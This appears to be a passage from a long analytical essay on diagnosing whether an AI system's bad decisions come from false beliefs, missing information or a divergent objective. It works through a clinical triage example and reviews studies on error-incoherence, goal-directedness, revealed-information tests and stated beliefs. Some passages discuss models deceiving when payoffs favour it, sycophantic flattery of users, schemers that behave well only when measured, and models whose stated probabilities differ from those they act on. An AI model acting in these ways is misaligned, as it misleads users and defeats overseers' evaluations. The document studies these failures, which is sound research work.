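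The experiment shows that beliefs can drive deception when the payoffs are fixed. It doesn't show that beliefs cause deception in deployed models, because the theory takes the agent's utility as given, and the 45% threshold depends on that utility. If the value of successful deception rises from 100 to 400, the threshold rises to 78%. An agent with the new payoffs that correctly believes it has a 60% chance of getting caught will deceive, and so will an agent with the original payoffs that wrongly believes the chance is 10%. The prompts also set beliefs imperfectly. A model that ignores fifty rounds of failure may have a fixed belief about risk, or may be following what it takes to be an instruction to act overconfidently.

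The choice of utility also partly supports the misalignment explanation, because the sycophantic agent wants approval while a user who asks a factual question wants the truth. If users approved of agreement more often than correction, the agent would flatter them even if all its beliefs were accurate. The sycophantic agent is therefore misaligned by the definitions used here, and its false beliefs only add to the situations in which its misalignment shows.

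Xu and colleagues recommend building systems with beliefs so pessimistic that deception never looks worthwhile. This remedy can work even when beliefs didn't cause the problem. If the triage assistant whose only fault is its ratio of 2 is convinced that the odds of illness are double their true value, it computes 2 × 2o, which equals the clinic's 4o, and flags every patient the clinic wants flagged. Its objective hasn't changed, so it will return to its old threshold once it learns the true risks.

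## Telling consistent divergence from random error

An assistant that halves the odds of illness and an assistant with a cost ratio of 2 will both leave the 30% patient unflagged every time they read the chart. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can make different decisions on the same chart. An investigator should rerun the case several times before investigating the assistant's beliefs or objectives. If the assistant flags the patient in nine runs out of ten, the one miss was probably random, because a fixed false belief or a fixed objective would have caused a miss in the other nine runs too.

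An intermittent failure is weak evidence for either explanation, but it doesn't rule out either one. Suppose the assistant has a ratio of 2, so it flags patients whose estimated risk is above 33%, and its estimate for this patient varies between 25% and 35% from run to run. It will flag the patient in some runs and not in others, even though its objective is stable and wrong. Repeated runs on a patient whose true risk is 25% would help, because estimates between 20% and 30% are all below 33% and the assistant would miss the patient every time.

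Ten runs can also be too few. An assistant that flags a patient in a quarter of runs will miss that patient ten times in a row about 6% of the time, but it will almost never miss the patient thirty times in a row.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this kind of rerunning into a measurement. They ask how much of a model's error is the same in every run and how much changes, using a standard decomposition from statistics:

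error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as its mistakes lose any consistent direction.

Suppose the assistant reads the 30% patient's chart ten times and flags the patient three times. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the clinic wants 1 and the assistant's average is 0.3.

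| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error | (7 × 1² + 3 × 0²) / 10 | 0.70 |
| Bias² | (1 − 0.3)² | 0.49 |
| Variance | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.21 / 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last figure equals the share of runs the assistant got right, as it always will on a single yes-or-no question. The measure becomes informative when we add up variance and error over many questions. For example, two assistants might each make the right decision 70% of the time across ten patients. If one is always right about seven patients and always wrong about the other three, its error-incoherence is 0. If the other is right in 70% of runs for every patient, its error-incoherence is 0.7.

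With more than two possible answers, it also matters whether the wrong answers agree. If an assistant choosing among four levels of urgency is right twice in ten runs and picks the same wrong level in seven of the others, its error-incoherence is 0.29. If its eight wrong answers split 3, 3 and 2 among the other levels, the figure is 0.46. (These examples use squared error. Hägele and colleagues' main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version, and they report similar patterns with both.)

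### How error-incoherence changes with length, size and difficulty

Hägele and colleagues tested a set of models that included some at the frontier as of summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs that unit tests could check (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-related attitudes such as willingness to be shut down. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In one of the most variable cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run, so a single answer could have supported either conclusion about its attitude to shutdown.

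Across all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This may be partly because models reason longer on harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason longer had a much smaller effect, and usually lowered error-incoherence slightly.

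The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this second trend noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

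They also averaged o4-mini's answers to the same question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change. The clinic could similarly take a majority vote of five runs. If the assistant flags a patient in 70% of runs, the vote flags that patient 84% of the time. If it flags the patient in only 30% of runs, the vote does so 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes an error more frequent if the assistant already makes it in most runs.

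Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### A consistent error can still be ignorance

That prediction treats bias as the sign of misalignment, but a model that lacks a fact will also be wrong in the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues say that failures dominated by bias correspond to "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". Yet on the 30% patient, the assistant that halves the odds and the assistant with a ratio of 2 both have a bias² of 1 and a variance of 0. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times most likely has a false belief about chemistry.

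A consistent execution error can also produce bias, as when an assistant always enters its flags in the wrong field of the clinic's software. The calculation assumes that the answer key is correct, so a model will appear biased if it reliably gives a right answer that the key marks wrong.

Hägele and colleagues further split bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. This helps to locate a badly specified objective, but it doesn't show whether the model was ignorant, because a model can fall short of its training objective either by not knowing something or by pursuing something else.

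*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the forum writer RobertM, makes a related objection. RobertM argues that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity, and that the smallest networks in the imitation experiment were clearly not misaligned in the second sense. Sohl-Dickstein, the "Hot Mess" paper's senior author, replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave a certain way. He is right about behaviour, but a lack of ability and a propensity need different fixes.

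RobertM also objects that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the errors. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias is highly "incoherent" by this measure, even though it is nearly always right. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the arithmetic but considers such a model safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would change across runs. He also argues that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This holds only if the schemer misbehaves during the tests, because a system that behaves well whenever someone is measuring adds neither bias nor variance.

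The two sides came closer on the wording. One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, and revised it. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence as their most robust finding.

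Even that finding has an alternative explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The difference between the longer and shorter halves would then come from the questions rather than the models. Under either explanation, an investigator can use the correlation to decide how many reruns to make, but the correlation doesn't establish that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

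Variance can also be deliberate or have a specific, fixable cause. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player would score as incoherent. A triage assistant might similarly flag a random 5% of low-risk patients to check its own accuracy. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that many inconsistent failures happen because a model loses track of something it read much earlier. If the clinic states its ratio of 4 at the start of a long session, the assistant may apply it to the two-hundredth chart in some runs but not in others. The failure would look random, but repeating the ratio just before the decision would fix it. The post predicts that such cases account for most of the measured incoherence, but its author had not tested this.

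### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Consistency alone doesn't show that a system is pursuing a goal, because a broken assistant that never flags anyone is also perfectly consistent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more demanding test, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

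The method starts with a candidate goal. For each level of success at that goal, it finds the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, which gives a range of predictions from clumsy to expert pursuit. It then takes the prediction that best fits the system's actual behaviour and measures how much better that prediction does than random guessing.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the rule that best predicts its behavior assigns that choice a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability this rule assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

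We can apply the same calculation to the two triage assistants, using five patients with risks of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%. Both assistants flag only the last two. Each scores about 0.20 per patient if the candidate goal is the clinic's, with a ratio of 4, and the full 0.69 if the candidate goal has a ratio of 2. Because the calculation uses the true risks, the assistant that halves the odds gets the full score for a ratio it doesn't use. If the investigator used the halved odds instead, both assistants would score 0.69 for a ratio of 4.

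A low score under the clinic's ratio could therefore result from any of the five causes. A low score under every ratio suggests random error, or a goal involving something the investigator didn't measure. MacDermott and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't proof that none exists. They look for goals defined over outcomes rather than actions, which excludes trivial goals like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function that rewards the agent for whatever it does.

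How easy a goal is to reach also matters. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area an agent was supposed to reach. The agent still behaved optimally, but its score for that goal fell because many other ways of behaving would have reached the target too. For the same reason, a harmful result that almost any action would have produced is poor evidence that the system was steering toward it.

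### How fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model with what it has shown it can do:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Everitt and colleagues estimated the model's abilities from separate sub-tasks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy readings of each block's height. They first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured with the same accuracy throughout. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

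The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what it could have achieved.

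This measure can distinguish the two triage assistants. On the same five patients, at the clinic's cost ratio of 4, both have a total expected cost of 3.4, while flagging at random would give 4.9. The assistant with correct odds could have reduced its expected cost to 2.9 by applying the clinic's ratio, so it scores (4.9 − 3.4)/(4.9 − 2.9), or 0.75. The assistant that halves the odds gives the same halved estimates when the investigator asks only for the risk. Applying a ratio of 4 to those estimates would give the same expected cost it achieved, 3.4, so it scores 1.

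The sub-task provides the extra information by asking the assistant what it believes, so the result is only as good as those answers. The result also depends on the assistant knowing how to use them. A model that doesn't realise it should combine the risk with the cost ratio will score low even if it doesn't have a different aim. Everitt and colleagues checked their logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

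| Cause | Pattern over repeated runs | Use of abilities shown on sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information about the world | Consistent | Full, unless the assistant could have asked for the information |
| False belief about the world | Consistent | Full, if the same error appears on the sub-task |
| Ignorance of what the user wants | Consistent if the guess is | Low until the clinic states its ratio |
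| Different objective | Consistent | Low even after the clinic states its ratio |
| Random or execution error | Usually inconsistent | Low, unless the sub-tasks go wrong just as often |

A low score in the fourth row does not necessarily mean that the model intends harm. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and these background goals compete with careful measurement. An assistant that skims charts to save time still has a different objective from the clinic's.

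Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find its way to a goal on a grid. The researchers decoded a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions from the model's internal activity, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. If an agent walked to the wrong square and its map showed the goal there, that would be evidence of a false belief.

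## Testing whether missing information could explain the choices

Reruns can show that the assistant leaves the same patients unflagged every time, but they can't show why. The clinic can learn more by following up its patients and comparing each decision with whether the patient was ill. Economists call this kind of record state-dependent choice data, because it shows how often a decision-maker took each action in each state of the world. For the triage assistant, it consists of four numbers: how many ill patients and how many healthy patients it flagged, and how many of each it didn't.

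With these numbers the clinic can test the most innocent explanation of a divergence, which is that the assistant weighed errors as the clinic does and reasoned correctly, but didn't know enough. A decision-maker's information structure describes which signals it receives in each state of the world. An investigator can rarely observe this directly. The assistant may have noticed a pattern in the charts that nobody else has, or it may have taken in very little of them. The clinic therefore tests whether any information structure could have produced the assistant's choices.

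### The test for improving switches

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, found the condition that answers this question. Someone who reasons correctly from what they know can't do better by replacing one of their actions with another across the board. The condition has become known as "no improving action switches". For every action a that the decision-maker takes and every alternative b:

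sum over s of P(a, s) × u(a, s) ≥ sum over s of P(a, s) × u(b, s)

Here P(a, s) is the share of all cases in which the decision-maker took action a and the state was s, and u(b, s) is the value of action b in that state. The condition is that replacing a with b in every case where the decision-maker chose a would not increase the total value.

Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 charts, flags 400 patients and leaves 600 unflagged. Doctors later examine everyone and find 150 ill patients in each group. At the clinic's ratio of 4, a missed illness counts as 4 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. Flagging the other 600 patients as well would have prevented 600 units of harm from missed illnesses and added 450 from false alarms. This would have reduced total harm by 150 units, so missing information alone cannot explain the choices.

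Suppose instead that 90 of the 600 and 210 of the 400 were ill. Flagging the 600 would avoid 360 units of loss but add 510. Leaving the 400 unflagged would avoid 190 units but add 840. Neither change would reduce the total loss, so the assistant passes the test.

| | 150 ill among the 600 | 90 ill among the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Illness rate among the unflagged | 25% | 15% |
| Illness rate among the flagged | 37.5% | 52.5% |
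| Saved by flagging the 600 | 600 | 360 |
| Cost of flagging the 600 | 450 | 510 |
| Result at a ratio of 4 | Fail | Pass |

The illness rates explain why the test works. An assistant with accurate beliefs and a ratio of 4 leaves a patient unflagged only if the risk, given everything it knows about that patient, is at most 20%. Some of these patients may have a risk of 5% and others 19%, but a large group of them can't turn out to be 25% ill. In the other direction, a very crude information structure is enough to explain a pass. If the assistant could see only whether a chart came from a pile with 15% ill patients or a pile with 52.5%, it would flag everyone in the second pile and nobody in the first. For a yes-or-no decision, the whole condition therefore comes down to:

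illness rate among the unflagged ≤ 1/(1 + k) ≤ illness rate among the flagged

Either false beliefs or a different objective could explain a failure. The assistant that halves the odds and the one with a ratio of 2 both leave patients unflagged up to a true risk of 33%, so either could produce an unflagged group that is 25% ill. Random slips could also produce the failing record. Swapping 160 randomly chosen patients from each group in the passing record would leave an average of 150 ill patients in both groups. Reruns can usually expose such slips, but no amount of outcome data can distinguish halved odds from the lower ratio.

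A pass is weak evidence in the assistant's favour, because the test uses only group averages. Suppose half of the 600 unflagged patients have a risk of 5% and the other half a risk of 30%. The group's illness rate is 17.5%, so the assistant passes even though the clinic wanted 300 of these patients flagged. The investigator can make the test stricter by splitting the group by something in the chart, such as a blood test result, and checking each part separately. If the blood test distinguishes the 5% patients from the 30% patients, the assistant fails the check on the 30% patients.

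The stricter test assumes that the assistant noticed the blood test result and understood it. Part of this is easier to check with an AI system than with a human doctor, because the clinic can log exactly what text the assistant received. If the result was in that text, an assistant that fails the stricter test but passes the cruder one may have overlooked it. In that case, it formed a false belief despite having the information, which calls for a different fix from adding a missing page to the chart.

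### Which objectives fit accurate beliefs

So far we have fixed the clinic's cost ratio and treated the assistant's information as unknown. Caplin and Martin also use their condition in reverse, to infer what a decision-maker wants. If we assume the assistant's beliefs are accurate, though perhaps based on limited information, we can ask which cost ratios would make its choices sensible.

In the failing record, 150 of the unflagged patients were ill and 450 were healthy. Leaving them unflagged makes sense only if 150 × k ≤ 450, so k is at most 3. Of the flagged patients, 150 were ill and 250 were healthy. Flagging them makes sense only if 150 × k ≥ 250, so k is at least 5/3. The record therefore fits any ratio from 5/3 to 3, which includes the ratio of 2 used as the example of a different objective but excludes the clinic's ratio of 4.

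The answer is a range because we don't know what the assistant knew. If an assistant can sharply separate ill patients from healthy ones, its decisions reveal little about its ratio, since almost any ratio would lead to the same decisions. In the passing record, where the two groups are further apart, every ratio from about 0.9 to 5.7 fits. That range includes both 4 and 2, so an assistant with a different objective can pass the test at the clinic's ratio if its information separates the two groups well enough.

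If we instead fix the ratio at 4 and let the assistant's beliefs be wrong by a constant factor, the failing record fits an assistant that multiplies the odds of illness by any number from about 0.42 to 0.75, including one that halves them.

### Comparing groups of patients

The claim that the system has accurate beliefs can become untenable once the investigator compares several kinds of patient. Suppose the charts record who smokes, and the clinic splits the failing record into smokers and nonsmokers.

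| Patients | Unflagged | Of these, ill | Flagged | Of these, ill | Cost ratios that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 1 to 1.5 |
| Non-smokers | 400 | 70 (17.5%) | 200 | 50 (25%) | 3 to 4.7 |
| Everyone | 600 | 150 (25%) | 400 | 150 (37.5%) | 1.7 to 3 |

The ranges for smokers and non-smokers don't overlap. A ratio of 2 fits the pooled record but neither group separately. The assistant left 200 smokers unflagged, 40% of whom were ill, while it flagged 200 non-smokers, 25% of whom were ill. Flagging those smokers instead of those non-smokers would have caught 30 more ill patients with the same number of flags, which is better at any positive ratio. If a missed illness is equally bad in a smoker and a non-smoker, and if the assistant knew which patients smoked, its beliefs about at least one group must be wrong.

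Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turns this reasoning into a statistical test for judges, doctors and hiring managers. He defines a systematic prediction mistake as a pattern of choices that no permitted objective could explain, whatever private information the decision-maker had, as long as their beliefs were accurate. To limit which objectives are permitted, the investigator has to name at least one feature that affects the risk but not the costs, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. In the example, that feature is smoking. Without such a feature, almost any choices would pass the test, because the investigator could make every group fit by giving smokers one cost ratio and non-smokers another.

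Rambachan suggests three ways to justify the choice of feature. Researchers can follow what earlier studies in the field assumed, appeal to law or social norms about what ought not to matter, or repeat the test under several assumptions and report how the results change. Appealing to norms can mislead an investigator who is testing an AI system. A clinic can declare that smoking must not affect how much a missed illness counts, but its assistant may still count smokers' illnesses for less. Rambachan states that the test can reject only the combination of accurate beliefs and the assumed restriction on the objective, so an investigator who relied on the clinic's declaration would call this assistant misinformed when it is actually misaligned.

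The test also can't detect an error that is the same for every case. Rambachan gives an example with two kinds of case whose true risks are 80% and 20%. A decision-maker who puts them at 67% and 33% has odds of 2 and 1/2 where the true odds are 4 and 1/4, so the contrast between the two is a quarter of what it should be. Someone who puts the risks at 75% and 43% has different beliefs but shrinks the contrast by the same factor. Their choices can reveal how much they shrink the contrast, but not how high they believe the risks are overall. The assistant that halves every patient's odds keeps the contrasts intact and ranks all its patients correctly, so it would pass as an accurate assistant with a ratio of 2.

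### What the test found for judges

Rambachan applied the test to pretrial release decisions by New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. He studied the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000, and sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. He then looked for misrankings, in which a judge released a group that missed court at a higher rate than the highest possible rate for a group the same judge had detained.

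After correcting for the number of tests, he found misrankings for at least 20% of these judges, and for as many as 32% depending on which features he allowed to affect a judge's objective. In one version he let each judge weigh errors differently by the defendant's race and age, so prejudice on either ground could not explain the result. Where the data showed the direction of the error, the judges acted as if the gap in risk between the riskiest and the safest defendants were smaller than it was. For each of these judges, the largest misranking involved defendants near one end of the risk scale.

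In his simulations, handing only the cases at the two ends of the scale to an algorithm did at least as well as the judges under every weighting of the errors he tried, and up to 20% better in the worst case consistent with the data. Under some weightings, replacing the same judges entirely did worse than letting them decide every case. They seemed to have information about defendants in the middle of the scale that the algorithm lacked. If a clinic finds that its triage assistant misjudges smokers, the assistant may similarly be worth keeping for everyone else.

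### Prejudice or a false belief about a group

Research on discrimination has long faced a more serious form of the smokers' problem. As Onuchic (2023) explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, economists traditionally distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which employers dislike hiring members of a group, from statistical discrimination, in which employers use group membership as a clue to productivity. The standard models of statistical discrimination assume that the employer's beliefs about the group are correct.

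Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020) argued in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that this leaves out employers with false beliefs about the group. Such employers turn away productive applicants, as prejudiced employers do, but might stop after seeing accurate figures. Rambachan cites their paper and one by Martin and Marx for the finding that researchers cannot use choices and outcomes to distinguish a decision-maker's tastes from their prior beliefs if every observed feature might affect both.

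Rambachan avoids this problem by comparing people within the group. Suppose the clinic accepts that the assistant may weigh smokers' illnesses differently, and splits the smokers by their blood test results. If the assistant flags smokers with a good result but not those with a bad result, who are ill more often, a lower weight on all smokers' illnesses can't explain its choices. If it ranks the smokers correctly by risk, a low weight on all smokers' illnesses and an underestimate of all smokers' risk remain equally good explanations.

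One decision-maker's prejudice can also give later decision-makers false beliefs. Onuchic describes a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) in which evaluators hold mistaken beliefs about one another and learn about a person partly from the reports of earlier evaluators, who may have been biased. Similarly, if some doctors took smokers' complaints less seriously and so recorded fewer diagnoses, an assistant trained on their notes could learn that smokers are healthier than they are, even if it weighs smokers' illnesses the same as anyone else's.

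### When the clinic doesn't see every outcome

The example has assumed that doctors examine all 1,000 patients. In practice they would probably examine only the 400 the assistant flagged, and the clinic would never learn how many of the other 600 were ill. Courts have the same gap in their records, since nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have turned up in court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Without other evidence, the number of ill patients among the 600 could be anything from 0 to 600, so the clinic can't fault the decision to leave them unflagged. At a ratio of 4, an assistant would then fail the test only if fewer than 20% of the patients it flagged were ill. Recording patients as healthy because they never came back is worse than recording their condition as unknown, since it makes the unflagged group look healthier than it was.

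The simplest solution is for doctors to examine a random sample of the unflagged patients. Where that isn't possible, Rambachan uses the fact that New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so he can use the behavior of those released to estimate a range for how the detained defendants would have behaved.

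The clinic can do the same with two versions of its assistant. Suppose it randomly sends another 1,000 similar patients to a version that flags 800 of them, and doctors find that 280 of those are ill. Between 280 and 480 of the 1,000 must then be ill, depending on how many of the 200 unexamined patients are. Apart from chance differences, the original assistant's patients have the same illness rate. It flagged 150 ill patients, so it left at least 130 ill patients unflagged. Flagging the 600 patients it left unflagged would have saved at least 520 units and added at most 470. The original assistant therefore fails the test at a ratio of 4, even though no doctor has examined any of those 600 patients.

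These calculations assume that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That is reasonable if "ill" means ill on the day the assistant read the chart. If it means "in hospital within a month", flagging a patient may prevent the hospital stay that would have justified the flag, and the assistant's best decisions will then look like false alarms.

Sometimes the analyst knows only how often each action is taken, such as how often a judge grants bail, and not the outcomes of individual decisions. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed Information*, study what can still be tested in this case. They derive a finite set of inequalities linking the objective, the prior belief about how common each state is, and the action frequencies. Given any two of these, an analyst can work out which values of the third are consistent with some information structure.

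Much less can be tested with so little data. In both of the clinic's records, the assistant flags 400 of 1,000 patients and 300 are ill, so action frequencies can't distinguish the record that fails from the one that passes. With 30% of patients ill and a ratio of 4, some information structure can explain any flag rate of 12.5% or more, but none can explain a lower one. At exactly 12.5%, all 125 flagged patients would have to be ill, and the other 175 ill patients would make up 20% of the 875 unflagged. If the clinic doesn't know how common illness is, a flag rate of 40% fits any illness rate from 8% to 52%. Doval and colleagues note that the question becomes trivial if the analyst may choose both the prior and the objective, because some combination always makes the decision-maker indifferent between its actions, which lets it choose them in any proportions.

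### How many patients the test needs

An assistant can fail by bad luck even when the outcomes are complete. Suppose its unflagged patients have an average risk of exactly 20%, so that it only just satisfies the condition at a ratio of 4. The chance that 150 or more of 600 such patients turn out to be ill is well below 1%. But if the clinic has followed up only 60 and found 15 ill, the illness rate is again 25%, and the same assistant would produce a result at least that bad about one time in five. These figures assume that the patients are independent. Sixteen variants of one written case, as in the ChatGPT Health test, provide less evidence than sixteen different patients would.

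Splitting patients into groups makes the test stricter but leaves fewer cases for each comparison. When Rambachan divided defendants by every recorded feature, he got 134,062 combinations with about four cases in each, so he trained a model on other judges' cases to predict each defendant's risk and compared ten levels of predicted risk instead. Searching many groups for a failure also turns up some by chance. Before he corrected for this, 48% to 56% of the judges appeared to make mistakes, roughly twice the share that remained afterwards. A clinic that checks its assistant on 23 groups of patients, such as smokers and asthmatics, should expect about one spurious failure at the usual 5% level even if the assistant is exactly at the threshold in every group.

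### Systems that misread their options

All these tests assume that the assistant knew which actions it could take. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, drops that assumption. In its model, an AI system picks its favourite option from a menu it may have misread. It might overlook an option or recommend something that wasn't on offer. For example, if a user asks for a paper from the economics literature, it might suggest one from a political science journal because it understands "economics" too broadly. The model requires only that when one menu contains everything in another, the system perceives it that way.

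This restriction alone can separate some misreadings from preferences. Suppose the assistant can now recommend a course of action. When the options are rest at home or a clinic appointment, it recommends rest. When the clinic adds the emergency department to the menu, it recommends the appointment. An agent that understood both menus would not do this, because the appointment was available in both. In the model, since the assistant considered rest in the smaller menu, it must also have considered rest in the larger one. It chose the appointment over rest there, so it prefers the appointment and must have overlooked it in the smaller menu.

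Kops and Tsakas prove that some preference and some such misreading can explain a system's recommendations if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle. If other menus implied in the same way that the assistant prefers rest to an appointment, no such misreading could explain its recommendations. Kops and Tsakas's results also show that a passing record usually fits several preference rankings, so the system's ranking may differ from the user's even when every recommendation agrees with what the user wants. They therefore go too far in suggesting that a system which passes needs only better training in interpreting its options.

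The investigator can recover the full ranking under the stronger assumption that whenever the system believes one menu contains another, it is right. The investigator can then offer each option alone to learn what the system believes it is, and infer the system's preferences from its choices on larger menus. The theory assumes that the system always gives the same answer to a given menu, so with a language model the investigator would first have to present each menu repeatedly to find a stable answer.

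### How the objective affects what a system learns

How much a decision-maker learns can depend on what it stands to gain, but the tests treat information as something it either has or lacks. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalyse an experiment by Dean and Neligh in which people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. People were right 67% of the time with the smallest reward and 75% with the largest. Their choices passed the test for improving switches at every reward, but they would have done better at the low reward if they had looked as carefully as they did at the higher ones. The same pattern appeared in most of the other tasks the paper examines, though not clearly in one where people judged angles. Caplin and colleagues report that a machine-learning system trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays also passed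 the test for improving switches but failed the stricter test, which requires that the amount learned stay the same when incentives change.

Misalignment can therefore cause missing information. An assistant that cares little about missed illnesses has little reason to read a chart closely, and it may pass the test at the clinic's ratio because its information is poor.

Training a system on the right objective can also leave it less informed. Developers often train a classifier with the user's relative weighting of errors built into the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this standard method with a two-step method that ignores the user's weighting during training and applies it to the finished predictions. They counted each case of the condition of interest 99 times as heavily as any other case.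 For pneumonia, the two-step method reduced the weighted loss by 7% on average over five runs, and its worst run beat the standard method's best, even though the standard method was trained directly to minimise that loss.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that a loss function rewards: choosing well given what the classifier has learned, and learning more. If the true risk is q and errors on ill patients count w times as much, the prediction that minimises the usual weighted loss is:

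w × q / (w × q + 1 − q)

With a weight of 99, a patient with a 10% risk should get a prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% risk should get 99%. Telling these two patients apart reduces the training loss only slightly, so training does little to teach the classifier how. At the clinic's ratio of 4, the predictions would be 31% and 80%. Training would then do much more to teach the difference, so the harm would probably be smaller.

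Final decisions improved less than the loss did. By the user's own measure, decisions about pneumonia got about 6% better, while those about an enlarged heart and lung infiltration stayed the same. In a cat-recognition task, the loss fell by 27% but decisions improved by only 0.1%, since the classifier was already nearly perfect. Autor and colleagues also point out that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at some extreme probabilities, so weighting could help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

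They call the result misalignment because the finished system serves the user less well. By the definitions used here, a classifier that has learned less from its X-rays is misinformed, and this one learned less because the developer tried to give it the right objective. The formula also implies that a classifier's output can differ from its estimate of the risk. An assistant trained with the clinic's ratio would ideally output 63% for the patient whose risk is 30%. It would not be overestimating the risk, because the 63% already includes the ratio of 4, and dividing its odds by 4 gives back 30%. If the clinic's software treated such outputs as probabilities and applied the 20% threshold to them, it would count the harm of a missed illness twice and flag every patient with a risk above about 6%.

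## Asking a model for its beliefs and checking the answers

A record of flags and illnesses doesn't contain the probability behind each decision, but the clinic can ask the assistant for it. Both assistants start flagging patients at a true risk of 33%. For a patient at that risk, the assistant that halves the odds would report 20% if it reports honestly, while the one with a ratio of 2 would report 33%.

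A wrong report can lead the clinic to misdiagnose the assistant. Suppose the assistant with the ratio of 2 reports 20% for these patients while acting on 33%. The clinic will conclude that the assistant shares its objective and try to correct its medical knowledge.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the probability a model states may differ from the one it acts on. The stated number may be just text, unconnected to whatever produces the decision. Training may also teach a model to state distorted probabilities.

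Economists who want honest probabilities from people often pay them by a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the risk is 30% expects a penalty of 0.210 for saying 30% and 0.224 for saying 18%. This works because people want money, and there is no obvious substitute for money with a language model. Stating a belief can also change what a person does next, but an investigator can avoid this problem with a model by asking for its belief in one conversation and its decision in another.

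### Whether the decision carries extra information

Yamin and colleagues found a way to test a model's stated beliefs without knowing what the model wants. If a stated belief is the model's real belief, knowing the model's action as well should not help us predict the true outcome any better.

Suppose the assistant states a risk of 30% for 200 patients and flags 100 of them. If it acts on 30% for all of them, its choice of which half to flag is unrelated to who is ill, so the two halves should have the same illness rate apart from chance. If 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the unflagged ones turn out to be ill, the assistant used information that its stated probability left out. This holds whatever its cost ratio, and even if the stated probability is inaccurate. For example, if 50 patients in each half are ill, the assistant underestimates the risk but passes the test.

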